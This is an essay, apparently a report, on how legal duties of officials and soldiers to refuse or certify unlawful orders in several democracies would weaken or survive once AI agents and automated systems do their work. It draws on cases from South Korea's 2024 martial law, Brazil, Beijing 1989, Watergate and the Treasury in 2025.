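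If an AI agent signs a contract that exceeds the budget, investigators would look for the official who gave it authority to spend. That official may not have known the agent would overspend, and in that case would not have acted wilfully. The agency would still have to account for the money, because another section requires controls that let it "fix responsibility" for overspending. Software could enforce the limit better than a person can by blocking any commitment larger than the remaining balance, as long as nobody can secretly switch the block off.

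Payments have a stronger safeguard. The Treasury may pay out money only after the agency head, or an officer or employee the head has authorised in writing, certifies the payment. Under section 3528 of Title 31, certifying officers are responsible for the legality of the payments they certify and may have to repay illegal ones themselves. An officer who is unsure whether a payment is legal can ask the head of GAO for a ruling before certifying it.

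Section 7217 may not cover an instruction to software, because the crime consists of asking an employee. Automation does not avoid the certification rule in the same way, because a payment is unlawful unless an authorised person has certified it. A law that forbids employees to do something no longer applies once software does it instead, but a law that requires an employee's signature before the government can act still applies.

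But a signature can become a formality when officers can't check most of what they sign. The Treasury makes more than a billion payments a year, and GAO has long accepted that certifying officers must rely on automated systems for many of them. An officer who certifies a file of 200,000 payments prepared by an AI agent is responsible for all of them but has examined almost none. GAO can excuse an officer who could not have found an error with reasonable diligence, so officers have less to fear from signing when they are less able to check the payments.

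### An audit of a political opponent

Suppose a White House aide telephones a tax examiner and asks the IRS to audit a senator who is running against the president. The aide has committed a crime by asking, whether or not the examiner complies. The examiner must report the call, and paragraph (b)(8) protects the examiner for doing so.

Protection for refusing is a little less certain. Section 7217 forbids the request but does not cover the audit, so the examiner would have to show that carrying out the audit would itself break the law. The examiner should win, because the First Amendment bars retaliation for political opposition and section 7214 of the tax code punishes revenue officials for "willful oppression under color of law". An examiner probably still has tenure too, though a senior manager at the Treasury may have lost it in June.

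Suppose the aide types the senator's name into an AI agent that selects returns for audit, writes to taxpayers and drafts legal demands for their records. If the agent passes the case to a human examiner, the aide has probably made the request "indirectly", and section 7217 applies. But the IRS conducts most audits by post, and an agent could do much of that work itself, in which case no officer or employee has received a request. Prosecutors could argue that the agent stands in for the employees whose work it does, but courts read criminal statutes narrowly and the wording favours the aide.

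If the agency used a model of the president's wishes, like the one Rozenshtein describes, the model might select the senator without any instruction, and it would be hard to say that anyone had made a request.

| Rule | The aide telephones an examiner | The aide instructs an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on requesting the audit | Applies | Applies if the agent passes the case to an employee; otherwise doubtful |
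| Duty to report the request | Binds the examiner | Binds nobody unless an employee receives the request |
| Protection for refusing | Covers the examiner | Covers staff who set up the aide's access, but nobody need take part later |
| Protection for reporting | Covers the examiner | Covers any eligible employee who finds out |
| Confidentiality of tax returns | Binds the aide and the examiner | Binds the aide |
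| The senator's constitutional rights | Bind the IRS | Bind the IRS |
| Record of the instruction | Perhaps none | A log, if the system keeps one |

Somebody at the IRS had to give the aide access to the agent, and could have refused. Tax returns are confidential, and White House staff may see one only if the president has personally signed a written request that names them. But once the aide has access, further audits need no more help from IRS staff, whereas human examiners would have a chance to refuse each new one.

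The log might be better evidence than anything a telephone call leaves, since it could show who typed the name and when. Federal records law covers recorded information in any form, so officials may not delete the log at will. But Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, caution that digital systems do not automatically produce the records that accountability needs, or store them in a form nobody can alter. Officials have also deleted messages they should have kept. In September 2026 a judge penalised the government because officials had erased Signal messages about staff cuts at FEMA, according to AFGE, which brought the case.

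The senator has some protection that does not depend on a conscientious employee. If the senator refuses to hand over records, the IRS must ask a court to enforce its demand. Under *United States v. Clarke* (2014), a taxpayer who can point to facts suggesting bad faith may question IRS officials about their reasons. A human examiner under oath might admit that the White House had called. An official who answers for the AI agent could truthfully say that the system chose the return, and the senator's lawyers would have to persuade the judge to order the logs released. They would also need a reason to suspect bad faith, and that often comes from an insider.

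### Can an agency act with no officer deciding?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government appoints its officers. The Supreme Court applies it to anyone in a continuing government post who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". An AI system cannot hold an office, so it cannot exercise that authority in its own right. The government would reply that the system is a tool and that the officer who uses it exercises the authority.

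That officer may not have to do much. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that patent judges were making decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. It gave the head of the Patent Office the power to review those decisions, but did not require the head to read any particular one. An agency could likewise appoint one official with the power to overrule any of a million decisions made by an AI system. The official would be answerable for those decisions, but the Appointments Clause would not require anyone to consider them.

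Statutes can set stricter rules about who may decide a case. The tax code gives most of its powers to the Treasury secretary or a delegate, and defines a delegate as an "officer, employee, or agency" of the department. Software is none of these, so if it decided a case, the taxpayer could argue that nobody with authority had done so.

In *Scar v. Commissioner* (1987), the Ninth Circuit threw out an IRS notice demanding tax from a couple over a mining venture they had nothing to do with. The law required the IRS to "determine" that the couple owed tax, and the notice itself showed that nobody had looked at their return. Later courts have mostly limited that ruling to notices that reveal such neglect on their face, so an automated system that writes more convincing notices might satisfy them even if officials give the cases no more thought.

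The 1998 law that created section 7217 also requires a supervisor to approve tax penalties personally and in writing, but exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied this exemption to uphold a penalty that a computer program had determined without a human examiner. The exemption made sense when computers did little more than arithmetic. If courts extend it to AI agents that exercise judgment, replacing human examiners with these agents would also remove the supervisor's check.

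Courts can still review what an agency does with software. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them set aside arbitrary "agency action", and the agency must give reasons for its actions. But since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have rarely let people question officials about how they reached a decision. An official who signed a machine's reasons without reading them would seldom have to admit it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI system acting online may not reveal that it belongs to the government, so its victims may not know whom to sue.

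The public may also have less say in the rules that the software applies. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that agencies normally have to publish draft regulations for comment, but that procurement has few such requirements. An agency that uses a contract to settle how an AI tool works may in effect be making policy. Goodwin and Salem want career officials to warn Congress when this happens, which again depends on having such officials and protecting them.

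Constitutional rights still apply when software replaces staff. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases decided by software without human involvement and found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. In 2022, after seven years of litigation, the state's supreme court held that the victims could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. They did not have to find an employee who had broken the law.

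### Whether software would be fairer

Officials with discretion can use it badly. In 2013 the Treasury's tax inspector general reported that IRS staff had singled out groups seeking tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny if their names included terms such as "Tea Party". An AI agent would have no reason to take a bribe or favour a relative. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI can make an office more transparent and even more legitimate, as long as people remain accountable for decisions and staff can verify that the systems work. A well-designed audit system could reject every request that named a particular taxpayer and report the attempt to the inspector general, which would protect the senator better than relying on one examiner's courage.

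This argument is strong for petty corruption, in which many officials each misuse a little power. It is weaker when the abuse comes from the top, because whoever controls the software can change its rules for everyone at once. Schmitz and Bryson accept that replacing a varied staff with similar systems could make an agency less able to resist extreme policies.

Software can also be unfair without anyone intending it. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS had been auditing Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others, even though the agency does not record race. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, which the IRS selected largely by algorithm. An examiner handling these cases would have had trouble noticing the pattern, and there was no order for anyone to refuse. The researchers could find it only because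 the government gave them access to the IRS's own data.

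## Comparable laws in other countries

American soldiers and officials carry most of the risk if they refuse an order and are wrong about the law. Other democracies divide that risk differently, and some have rules under which the state cannot lawfully act until a parliament or a human official agrees. It helps to compare these laws by who has to act, what happens to that person after a mistake, and what remains of the rule once software does the person's job.

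### Soldiers who may refuse

Germany's Soldiers Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, 1956) forbids soldiers to follow an order if doing so would be a crime. Section 11 also allows them to ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose.

Many other unlawful orders are still binding. *Befehl und Gehorsam*, the Bundeswehr's slides for teaching German army recruits, includes any order that breaks a statute without being criminal, or that breaches international law only slightly. The principle is "first obey, then complain". In the slides' example, a troop leader tells a soldier to cross a junction against a red light. This is normally only a traffic offence, so the soldier must obey. But the order stops being binding if it is likely to lead to a crime such as manslaughter, which the soldier has to judge at the junction.

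A German soldier who openly defies an order, or still refuses after a superior has repeated it, can face up to three years in prison. Section 11 excuses a soldier who wrongly thought that an order violated dignity or had no official purpose, but only if the mistake was unavoidable and the soldier could not reasonably have filed a complaint instead. Obeying is safer, as in the United States, because a soldier who carries out a criminal order is guilty only if they realised it was criminal or the circumstances they knew of made it obvious. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2009), had to consider that excuse in a case about degrading mock hostage-takings during army training.

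In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a German major, refused to continue working on an army software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, holding that freedom of conscience protected his refusal. Michael New, the American medic, made a similar objection to a whole operation and lost his case. Pfaff's case suggests that the law can protect engineers far from any battlefield if courts are willing to consider the purpose of their work.

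Germany's Soldiers Act defines a soldier as someone in military service, and German military law defines an order as an instruction from a superior to a subordinate. A general who enters a target into an autonomous weapon system has therefore arguably given no order. Section 11 of the Act, which covers soldiers' duty to obey, would then apply to nobody, and section 10, which allows superiors to give orders only within the law, might not apply either. The general would still have to obey the criminal law and the constitution.

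Good wording also does little without independent courts. Under East Germany's criminal code, reprinted in gvoon's *Strafgesetzbuch* (1977), soldiers bore no criminal responsibility for refusing an order that would violate international law or a criminal statute. Border guards nevertheless shot people trying to flee. Courts convicted some of the guards, but only after East Germany had ceased to exist.

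Article 20(4), added to West Germany's constitution in 1968, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. It protects soldiers and clerks as well as private citizens. But it covers only an attack on the whole system, and a court would probably rule on the resistance only if it had succeeded. Automation leaves the right in place but removes the most effective way to use it, which is for officials to stop working.

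Israel's rule on unlawful orders comes from the trial over a massacre at Kafr Qasim, where border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers in October 1956. The villagers were coming home after a curfew that most of them had not heard about. Judge Benjamin Halevy held that soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality flies over it "like a black flag". For less obviously unlawful orders, the rule is much like the American one. The court convicted eight men and sentenced one to 17 years, but all were free by 1960. The brigade commander who had imposed the curfew paid a token fine.

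The black flag test requires a person who can see what is wrong. The Cove, an Australian Army journal, discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify targets in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that people sometimes approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. If the officers were right, even a plainly illegal strike could have looked routine to the person approving it.

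South Korea is still deciding when soldiers may refuse orders. Its law requires them to obey superiors' official orders and has no express exception for illegal ones. The government began to reconsider after President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and the National Assembly revoked it within hours (Xinhua, *S. Korean parliament passes bill to extend independent counsel probe*, 2026). A bill would let soldiers refuse "clearly unlawful" orders without harm to their careers, and would forbid superiors to give orders that violate the constitution (Hwang, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*, 2025).

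South Korea's defence ministry first supported soldiers' right to refuse unlawful orders but has since become more cautious. By June 2026 it was considering a system in which soldiers would first raise an objection so that the order could be assessed, and could refuse only in certain cases. The ministry might list the orders that soldiers could refuse, such as those connected with illegal martial law. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that opposition lawmakers fear a broader right would disrupt the chain of command.

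The procedure's effect depends largely on whether soldiers who object may wait for an answer before acting. If they may, even a timid objection could delay an illegal operation until the legislature meets. If they have to carry on, the procedure would have done little in December 2024, when the events lasted one night.

### Officials who object before they obey

Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act makes civil servants personally responsible for the legality of what they do. An official who doubts that an order is legal must tell their immediate superior and, if that superior insists on the order, the next one up. If the higher superior confirms the order, in writing if the official asks, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it. A confirmed order does not cover conduct that violates human dignity, or that the official can recognise as a criminal or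 regulatory offence.

This procedure takes less courage than refusing. The official does not have to be right or even sure about the law, and keeping quiet is riskier than speaking up. It also forces a more senior person to take responsibility by name. Its weakness is that two determined superiors can make an official carry out an order that is illegal but not an offence.

In France an official must disobey an order only if it is both manifestly illegal and likely to do serious harm to a public interest. This rule is now in the civil service code, but it dates from the *Langneur* decision of 1944, in which the country's highest administrative court upheld the punishment of a municipal employee who, on the mayor's orders, had helped people obtain unemployment benefits they were not entitled to. The rule protects elected leaders from constant obstruction, but it makes refusal risky, because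 an official who misjudges either condition can be disciplined.

Liability can also come much too late. In 1998 a French court convicted Maurice Papon, a former official in Bordeaux, of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in deporting Jews during the Second World War. Four years later France's highest administrative court made the state pay half the damages because the government had also been at fault. If software had compiled the deportation lists, a claim against the state would still be available, but the duty to disobey would have bound only the remaining officials.

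A code with statutory backing requires British civil servants to act with integrity and comply with the law. Those who think they are being asked to break the code can complain to managers and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. If that fails and they still cannot carry out the instruction, the code says they must resign. The minister can then look for someone else who is willing to carry it out.

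The most senior officials in Britain have a better option. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its top official, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. An accounting officer who thinks a plan is irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value for money can ask the minister for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official must carry out the plan, but the minister takes responsibility, the public auditor receives the papers, and the government normally publishes them.

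In April 2022 the Home Office's top official, Matthew Rycroft, asked for a ministerial direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because he saw too little evidence that it would deter enough people to justify its cost. The home secretary gave the direction, the elected government's policy went ahead, and Rycroft kept his job. Parliament learned of his objection within days without anyone having to leak it.

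South Korea has proposed stronger protection for officials than for soldiers. Its National Public Service Act has required officials to obey their superiors since 1949. According to Asia Business Daily's *From Obedience to Conviction*, the original law also gave them a right to state their opinion, which the country's military rulers removed in 1963. In November 2025 the government proposed to delete the duty of obedience and let officials refuse an instruction if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is unlawful. Under the proposal, agencies could not discipline officials or deny them promotion for refusing.

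The bill's most important words are "reasonable grounds", because they would protect an official who was reasonably mistaken. American law protects whistleblowers in this way, but perhaps not employees who refuse. The government planned to send the bill to the National Assembly by the end of 2025 and expected it to take effect about six months after it passed. The government also required every civil servant to take lessons on the constitution, with at least ten hours for new recruits, according to Financial News' *All Civil Servants Required to Take Annual Constitutional Education* (2025).

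### Armies that need permission

Britain's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament now gives that consent by passing a new Armed Forces Act every five years, and both houses approve an order renewing it in each year between. The 2021 act allowed renewals only until the end of 2026.

Under the act, disobeying a lawful command can bring up to ten years in prison. If Parliament let the act lapse, the army would still exist, but soldiers would no longer have an enforceable duty to obey. The House of Commons can therefore threaten to take away a government's power to compel its soldiers.

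That threat works only on people. Drones and ground robots don't need a disciplinary code to operate, so a lapse would leave an automated force working as before. Parliament's yearly cap on personnel, like the American one, would not cover machines. The 1689 text would apply better to them, since an army of machines is arguably still a standing army, and Parliament could also refuse to pay for it.

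Germany's constitution limits the army more directly. Under Article 87a, the government may deploy the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. They may help after a disaster, for example. They may also support the police against organised armed insurgents if the police cannot cope, but must stop if either house of parliament demands it. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed the army to use military weapons at home in a disaster of catastrophic scale, but said that danger from a crowd of demonstrators does not meet that standard.

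The court also treats the armed forces as deployed when either their personnel or their equipment is used to threaten or intimidate. Under this rule, an army patrol system that stopped protesters would clearly be a deployment, even with no soldier nearby. American judges have never settled whether the Posse Comitatus Act would cover such a system. The German rule might not cover robots that the army had permanently handed over to the police, but it does cover equipment as well as soldiers while the army is running that equipment.

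Germany's law on fighting abroad is less suited to automation. The Bundestag, the lower house, must approve foreign deployments of armed forces. A 2005 statute defines such a deployment as one in which "soldiers" are, or are likely to be, involved in armed operations. A crew that flies a drone from a base in Germany is presumably involved. But if an autonomous weapon needed no crew, a government could argue that the statute did not apply, much as American presidents have over "hostilities".

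South Korea's Martial Law Act restricts both specific groups and a specific act. In July 2025 the National Assembly amended it to bar soldiers and police from the Assembly's grounds without the Speaker's permission, and to forbid anyone to obstruct members on their way in. A robot at the gate might not count as a soldier under the first rule, but it could obstruct a member, and the person who sent it would be responsible under the second.

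### Decisions that need a person

Germany passed section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act in 2016. The section, reprinted in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Ludwigs and Velling point out in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that a related provision still requires authorities to investigate the facts when the procedure is automated.

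Notices about the broadcasting fee are a typical use of automated decisions in Germany. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue them automatically, but repeats the condition that the decision involve no discretion. Tax offices there can also assess returns by computer, under a separate law. A taxpayer can have an official review the case by writing an explanation in a field provided for that purpose.

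In the detention example, section 35a would require a person at the start, to issue the order to disperse. German police may break up an unlawful assembly but don't have to, so the order involves discretion and software could not issue it alone. Most German states have the same rule as section 35a for their own police.

Section 35a has two large gaps. It covers only formal decisions, not the software that compiles a list of names or steers a robot. It also doesn't apply if an official clicks "approve", however little thought the official gives the decision. An unlawful automated decision also usually stays in force until somebody challenges it.

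EU data protection law deals with part of the second gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, so a human's final approval does not always take a decision outside Article 22. American agencies have reasoned the opposite way, declaring that a tool was not "high-impact" because it only informed an officer's decision.

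Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive with similar wording covers the police, and national security is outside EU data protection law. Britain kept the right after leaving the EU but narrowed it in 2025, so that most fully automated decisions are lawful if people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

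France has stricter rules for its public authorities. Software alone may not decide an administrative appeal, so a person can appeal an unfavorable automated decision to a human. In 2018 the Constitutional Council also ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also be able to explain in detail how the system reached its result, which would be difficult with many modern AI systems.

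Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used by police and border agencies, so that a person can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with enough training and authority. If a system identifies somebody remotely by their face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of them until as late as December 2027.

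Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a human overseer's main job is to catch errors. The article gives the overseer a stop button but no protection from dismissal for using it, and no right to refuse a superior's unlawful order. Those protections have to come from civil service law. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Which rules need courage, and which survive automation

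| Rule | Who has to act | Cost of a mistake to that person | Effect once software does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| German soldier's refusal | The soldier | Up to three years in prison, unless excused | Lost |
| German official's objection | The official | Little | Lost |
| French official's duty to disobey | The official | Disciplinary action | Lost |
| British written direction | The department's top official | Little | Survives, but with fewer staff to spot problems |
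| Renewal of British armed forces law | Parliament | None | Much weaker against machines |
| German limit on using the army at home | A court or parliament | None | Survives |
| Section 35a | An official with discretion | Little | Survives, though approval can become a formality |
| EU right on automated decisions | The person affected | The cost of a failed challenge | Survives outside national security |

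Refusal takes the least courage where the state cannot act lawfully until someone agrees. A British legislator can decline to vote for renewal, and a German official can leave a decision unsigned, whereas a soldier at a protest has to defy a commander. Procedures for objecting require more courage, but they make disagreement a normal part of the job. The French and Israeli duties require the most, because they apply only in extreme cases, which one person has to recognise alone.

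Rules that take little courage to use do not always survive automation. Britain's renewal vote is one of these, and it would do little to restrain machines. The rules that survive best restrict what the state may do, whether people or machines do it. South Korea's constitution has another such rule, which lets prosecutors charge a sitting president with insurrection. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. A president who used machines for the same purpose would face the same charge, whereas an American president might be immune.

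Someone still has to enforce these rules, usually a court, and usually after they have been broken. *Bringing the Courts to the Constitution* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that since March 2026 South Korea's Constitutional Court has been able to hear complaints that other courts' judgments violate constitutional rights. This wider access helps people who have no insider to rely on, but it would not stop a round-up on the day it happens.

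How hard a rule is to repeal also matters. Changing Article 87a takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of the German parliament, while an ordinary majority can add exceptions to section 35a. Austria has considered allowing more automation than Germany does. A ministerial draft published by the Austrian parliament provides for fully automated written decisions even in administrative penal cases, which cover minor offences.

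The main gap is the use of force abroad, which Section 35a does not cover and the EU's rules on automated decisions and human oversight exclude. Governments have mostly filled the gap with policies that a minister can change, such as the British defence ministry's requirement of "appropriate human oversight". According to The Cove, Australian commanders in a coalition in practice work to whichever standard an ally has built into its targeting tool. An officer with a duty to refuse under one country's law may then see only as much as another country's engineers decide to show.

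## Episodes in which soldiers and officials refused

A rule that lets people refuse has an effect only if somebody uses it. In several well-documented crises, soldiers and officials in South Korea, Brazil, China and the United States refused or stalled orders from the top of their governments. Some stopped the plans, while others only delayed them or were replaced by people more willing to carry them out.

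### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. South Korea's National Assembly can end martial law by a majority vote, so he tried to keep its members from voting. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (Moon, 2025), in which the Constitutional Court removed him from office, he told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". He also telephoned the national police chief six times, and police sealed off the Assembly. Enough members got in, some by climbing the walls, to vote down martial law at 1:02 a.m.

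Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, explains that the first helicopters carrying troops needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. Kim refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes, and they landed only 82 minutes before the vote. He was applying an ordinary rule about flights, so he did not have to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

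Some military lawyers did judge the orders themselves. According to Won, a colonel and six colleagues at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected that seizing the election commission's servers would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. The legal director of the Army's First Corps advised that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. That corps sent no troops, although others did. The corps may have differed in other ways, but this is unusually good evidence that legal advice changed what soldiers did.

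The best-known refusal, by Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, is harder to judge. At 12:42 a.m. his superior ordered him to enter the Assembly's main building and pull out the members. Fifteen of his soldiers were already climbing into the grounds. Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) reports that Cho first said he understood, then rang back about a minute later to ask his superior to reconsider. He later told investigators that he did not know the law but clearly felt that this should not be done. Cho became famous for telling 50 reinforcements to wait at Seogang Bridge, but their leader put that call at about 1:20 a.m., after the Assembly had voted. It probably mattered more that Cho, by his own account, never passed the order to remove members on to the fifteen soldiers inside.

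Cho did pass on a revised order to clear a path for other troops bringing members out. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* also describes evidence that he had told units to go in with batons. The defence ministry gave him a medal in 2025 for refusing illegal orders, and a special prosecutor declined to charge him. A second special prosecutor charged him in August 2026 with taking part in the insurrection, as The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports. His lawyers say he sent troops believing it was a surprise counter-terrorism drill, then deliberately held them back. At his first hearing, in November, the judges rebuked the prosecutors over their evidence, according to Edaily's *'회군 지시' 조성현 사건 재판부 "이렇게 하면 안돼" 특검 질타* (2026).

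Another court acquitted eight former soldiers because they had followed orders without knowing the details (Seoul Shinmun's *내란죄 ‘국헌문란’ 엄격히 따지는 법원… 종합특검 추가 기소 사건 입증 난항 우려*, 2026). An officer who realises halfway through that an operation is illegal, and stops, may therefore run more legal risk than one who never asks whether it is legal. The prosecutors can fairly reply that Cho had sent the troops himself. A law professor quoted by Hankyoreh 21 thinks that holding the troops back should reduce Cho's blame but not spare him a trial.

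The national police chief also carried out only part of what Yoon wanted. He sealed off the Assembly but did not help arrest the politicians on Yoon's list. Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* reports that the Constitutional Court dismissed him for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful. A criminal court then sentenced him to 12 years, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

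Yoon also declared martial law without the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers, which were required to ensure that he had their consent. The troops moved anyway. The prime minister signed a proclamation afterwards to hide the defect, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). A signature requirement does little if the people carrying out the order do not check for the signatures.

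Prosecutors also allege that, before the declaration, the counterintelligence chief blocked the promotion of generals who opposed martial law (Financial News, 2026). In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang two months before the declaration, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). The drone flights went ahead, and presumably needed far fewer people than occupying a parliament.

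### Brazil after the 2022 election

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. In the following weeks he showed the heads of the armed forces draft decrees that would have kept him in power. The army chief, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force chief, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, told police they had refused. They said the navy chief had offered his support.

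Freire Gomes gave a legal reason. According to Brazil Reports, he said he told the president that the army would not go along with any break with the country's institutions, and that anyone who attempted one could face prosecution. But DW's *Brazil military leaders told police Bolsonaro mulled a coup* quotes him as also saying that, "under the conditions at the time", the military had no way to reverse the result, which sounds more like a judgment about whether a coup could work. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that American officials had spent months privately warning Brazilian officers that the United States would not support a coup, which would have made success less likely.

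Baptista thought an attempt might have taken place if Freire Gomes had agreed. He also recalled that Bolsonaro got "scared" when he saw how little military support he had (The Brazilian Report, 2024). The two commanders disagree about whether Freire Gomes threatened to arrest the president (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Legal arguments were also made in support of Bolsonaro's proposals. Freire Gomes said that the justice minister, Anderson Torres, had attended one or two meetings to explain their legal points. In June 2025 the Supreme Court had Torres and Freire Gomes confront each other in person about this, according to the court record published by Congresso em Foco (2026).

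In September 2025 the court convicted Bolsonaro, Torres and the navy chief. Bolsonaro is serving a 27-year sentence under house arrest, although a majority of the court has upheld a law that could shorten it (The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026). The navy chief faced the same criminal law as Freire Gomes but made the opposite choice, so fear of punishment cannot fully explain Freire Gomes's refusal.

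The refusal worked although hardly anyone below the top ranks had to make a choice. Bolsonaro could have dismissed Freire Gomes, but he had only weeks left in office and no guarantee that the army would follow a replacement. The commanders were also imperfect guardians of the constitution. Their accounts became public only in March 2024, and a Brazilian Senate document records that a congressional inquiry accused Freire Gomes of neglecting his duty.

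### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989 the Beijing Military Region ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, to take about 15,000 soldiers into the capital, where China's leaders were about to declare martial law against student-led protests. Xu passed the order on to his headquarters but refused to lead the troops himself. A recording of his court-martial, which appeared online in late 2025, shows him arguing that the protests were a political problem that needed a political solution, and that wider state bodies should have discussed the order. He did not claim a legal right to disobey. The court-martial sentenced him to five years in prison.

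The 38th Group Army went to Beijing under officers other than Xu. Crowds blocked the first troops, most of whom were unarmed, and the leadership spent the next two weeks assembling a much larger force from several regions. On the night of 3 June, soldiers of the 38th fired on people along the western approach to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of deaths across the city range from several hundred to several thousand. Commanders of the 28th Group Army also stalled when crowds surrounded their vehicles, and the military later demoted them.

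Xu risked more than any of the Brazilian commanders and achieved much less. The leadership had time and plenty of other units, and no legislature or court could intervene.

### The Justice Department in 1973 and 2021

President Nixon faced a similar refusal but needed only one official willing to carry out his order. On 20 October 1973 he ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the White House tapes in the Watergate investigation. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's dismissal only for "extraordinary improprieties", and Richardson had promised the Senate that he would respect Cox's independence. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, next in line, dismissed Cox that evening.

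The refusals did not save Cox's job, but they made his dismissal far more politically damaging for Nixon. After a public outcry, Nixon agreed within days to hand over some tapes and soon had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. In November a federal judge ruled that dismissing Cox had been illegal because the regulation was still in force. Jaworski then won the Supreme Court case over the remaining tapes, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the press, Congress and the courts, though the resignations gave all of them something to react to.

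In January 2021 President Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his claim that he had won the 2020 election, and senior officials there refused together. Jeffrey Clark, a department official, had drafted a letter telling Georgia's leaders that the department had "significant concerns" about the result. Acting Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, would not sign it, because their investigators had found no fraud that could have changed the outcome. Trump considered replacing Rosen with Clark.

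Donoghue asked the heads of the department's divisions what they would do if Trump replaced Rosen, and those he reached said they would resign. He and others told Trump this in the Oval Office on 3 January, and after a meeting of about three hours Trump kept Rosen. Unlike Nixon, who had dealt with refusals one at a time until he reached somebody who complied, Trump learned in advance that Rosen's replacement would be running a department without leaders.

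Richardson, Ruckelshaus, Rosen and Donoghue were political appointees, and no statute protected their jobs. They had reputations and other careers, which made resignation less frightening for them than for a clerk. Rosen and Donoghue's power in 2021 depended on Clark needing them. If AI agents could have run the divisions, the threat to resign would have been much weaker, although the resignations would still have caused a scandal.

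### The Treasury's payment system in 2025

David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, oversaw the systems that make most federal payments. In January 2025 people working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sought access to these systems, and officials wanted to use them to hold back foreign aid. Lebryk objected that the Treasury had no legal authority to stop a payment that another agency had properly certified. The department placed him on leave, and he announced his retirement on 31 January, after more than 35 years in government.

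Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then approved the access. Tom Krause, a software executive who led the DOGE team at the Treasury, took over Lebryk's duties. The Treasury said the access was "read-only", but later disclosed in court filings that a staff mistake had briefly given a young engineer on the team the ability to alter one database. On 8 February a federal judge in New York blocked the team's access. Later rulings relaxed the ban as the Treasury trained and vetted the team.

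Of these cases, this one comes closest to testing whether control of software can replace an official's consent, and the result is mixed. As with the White House aide in the tax audit example, the team did not need Lebryk's agreement again once it had access. But it still depended on the Treasury's own engineers. According to the department's filings, staff helped set up a step that held back foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. They could have refused too, although by then they had seen what happened to Lebryk.

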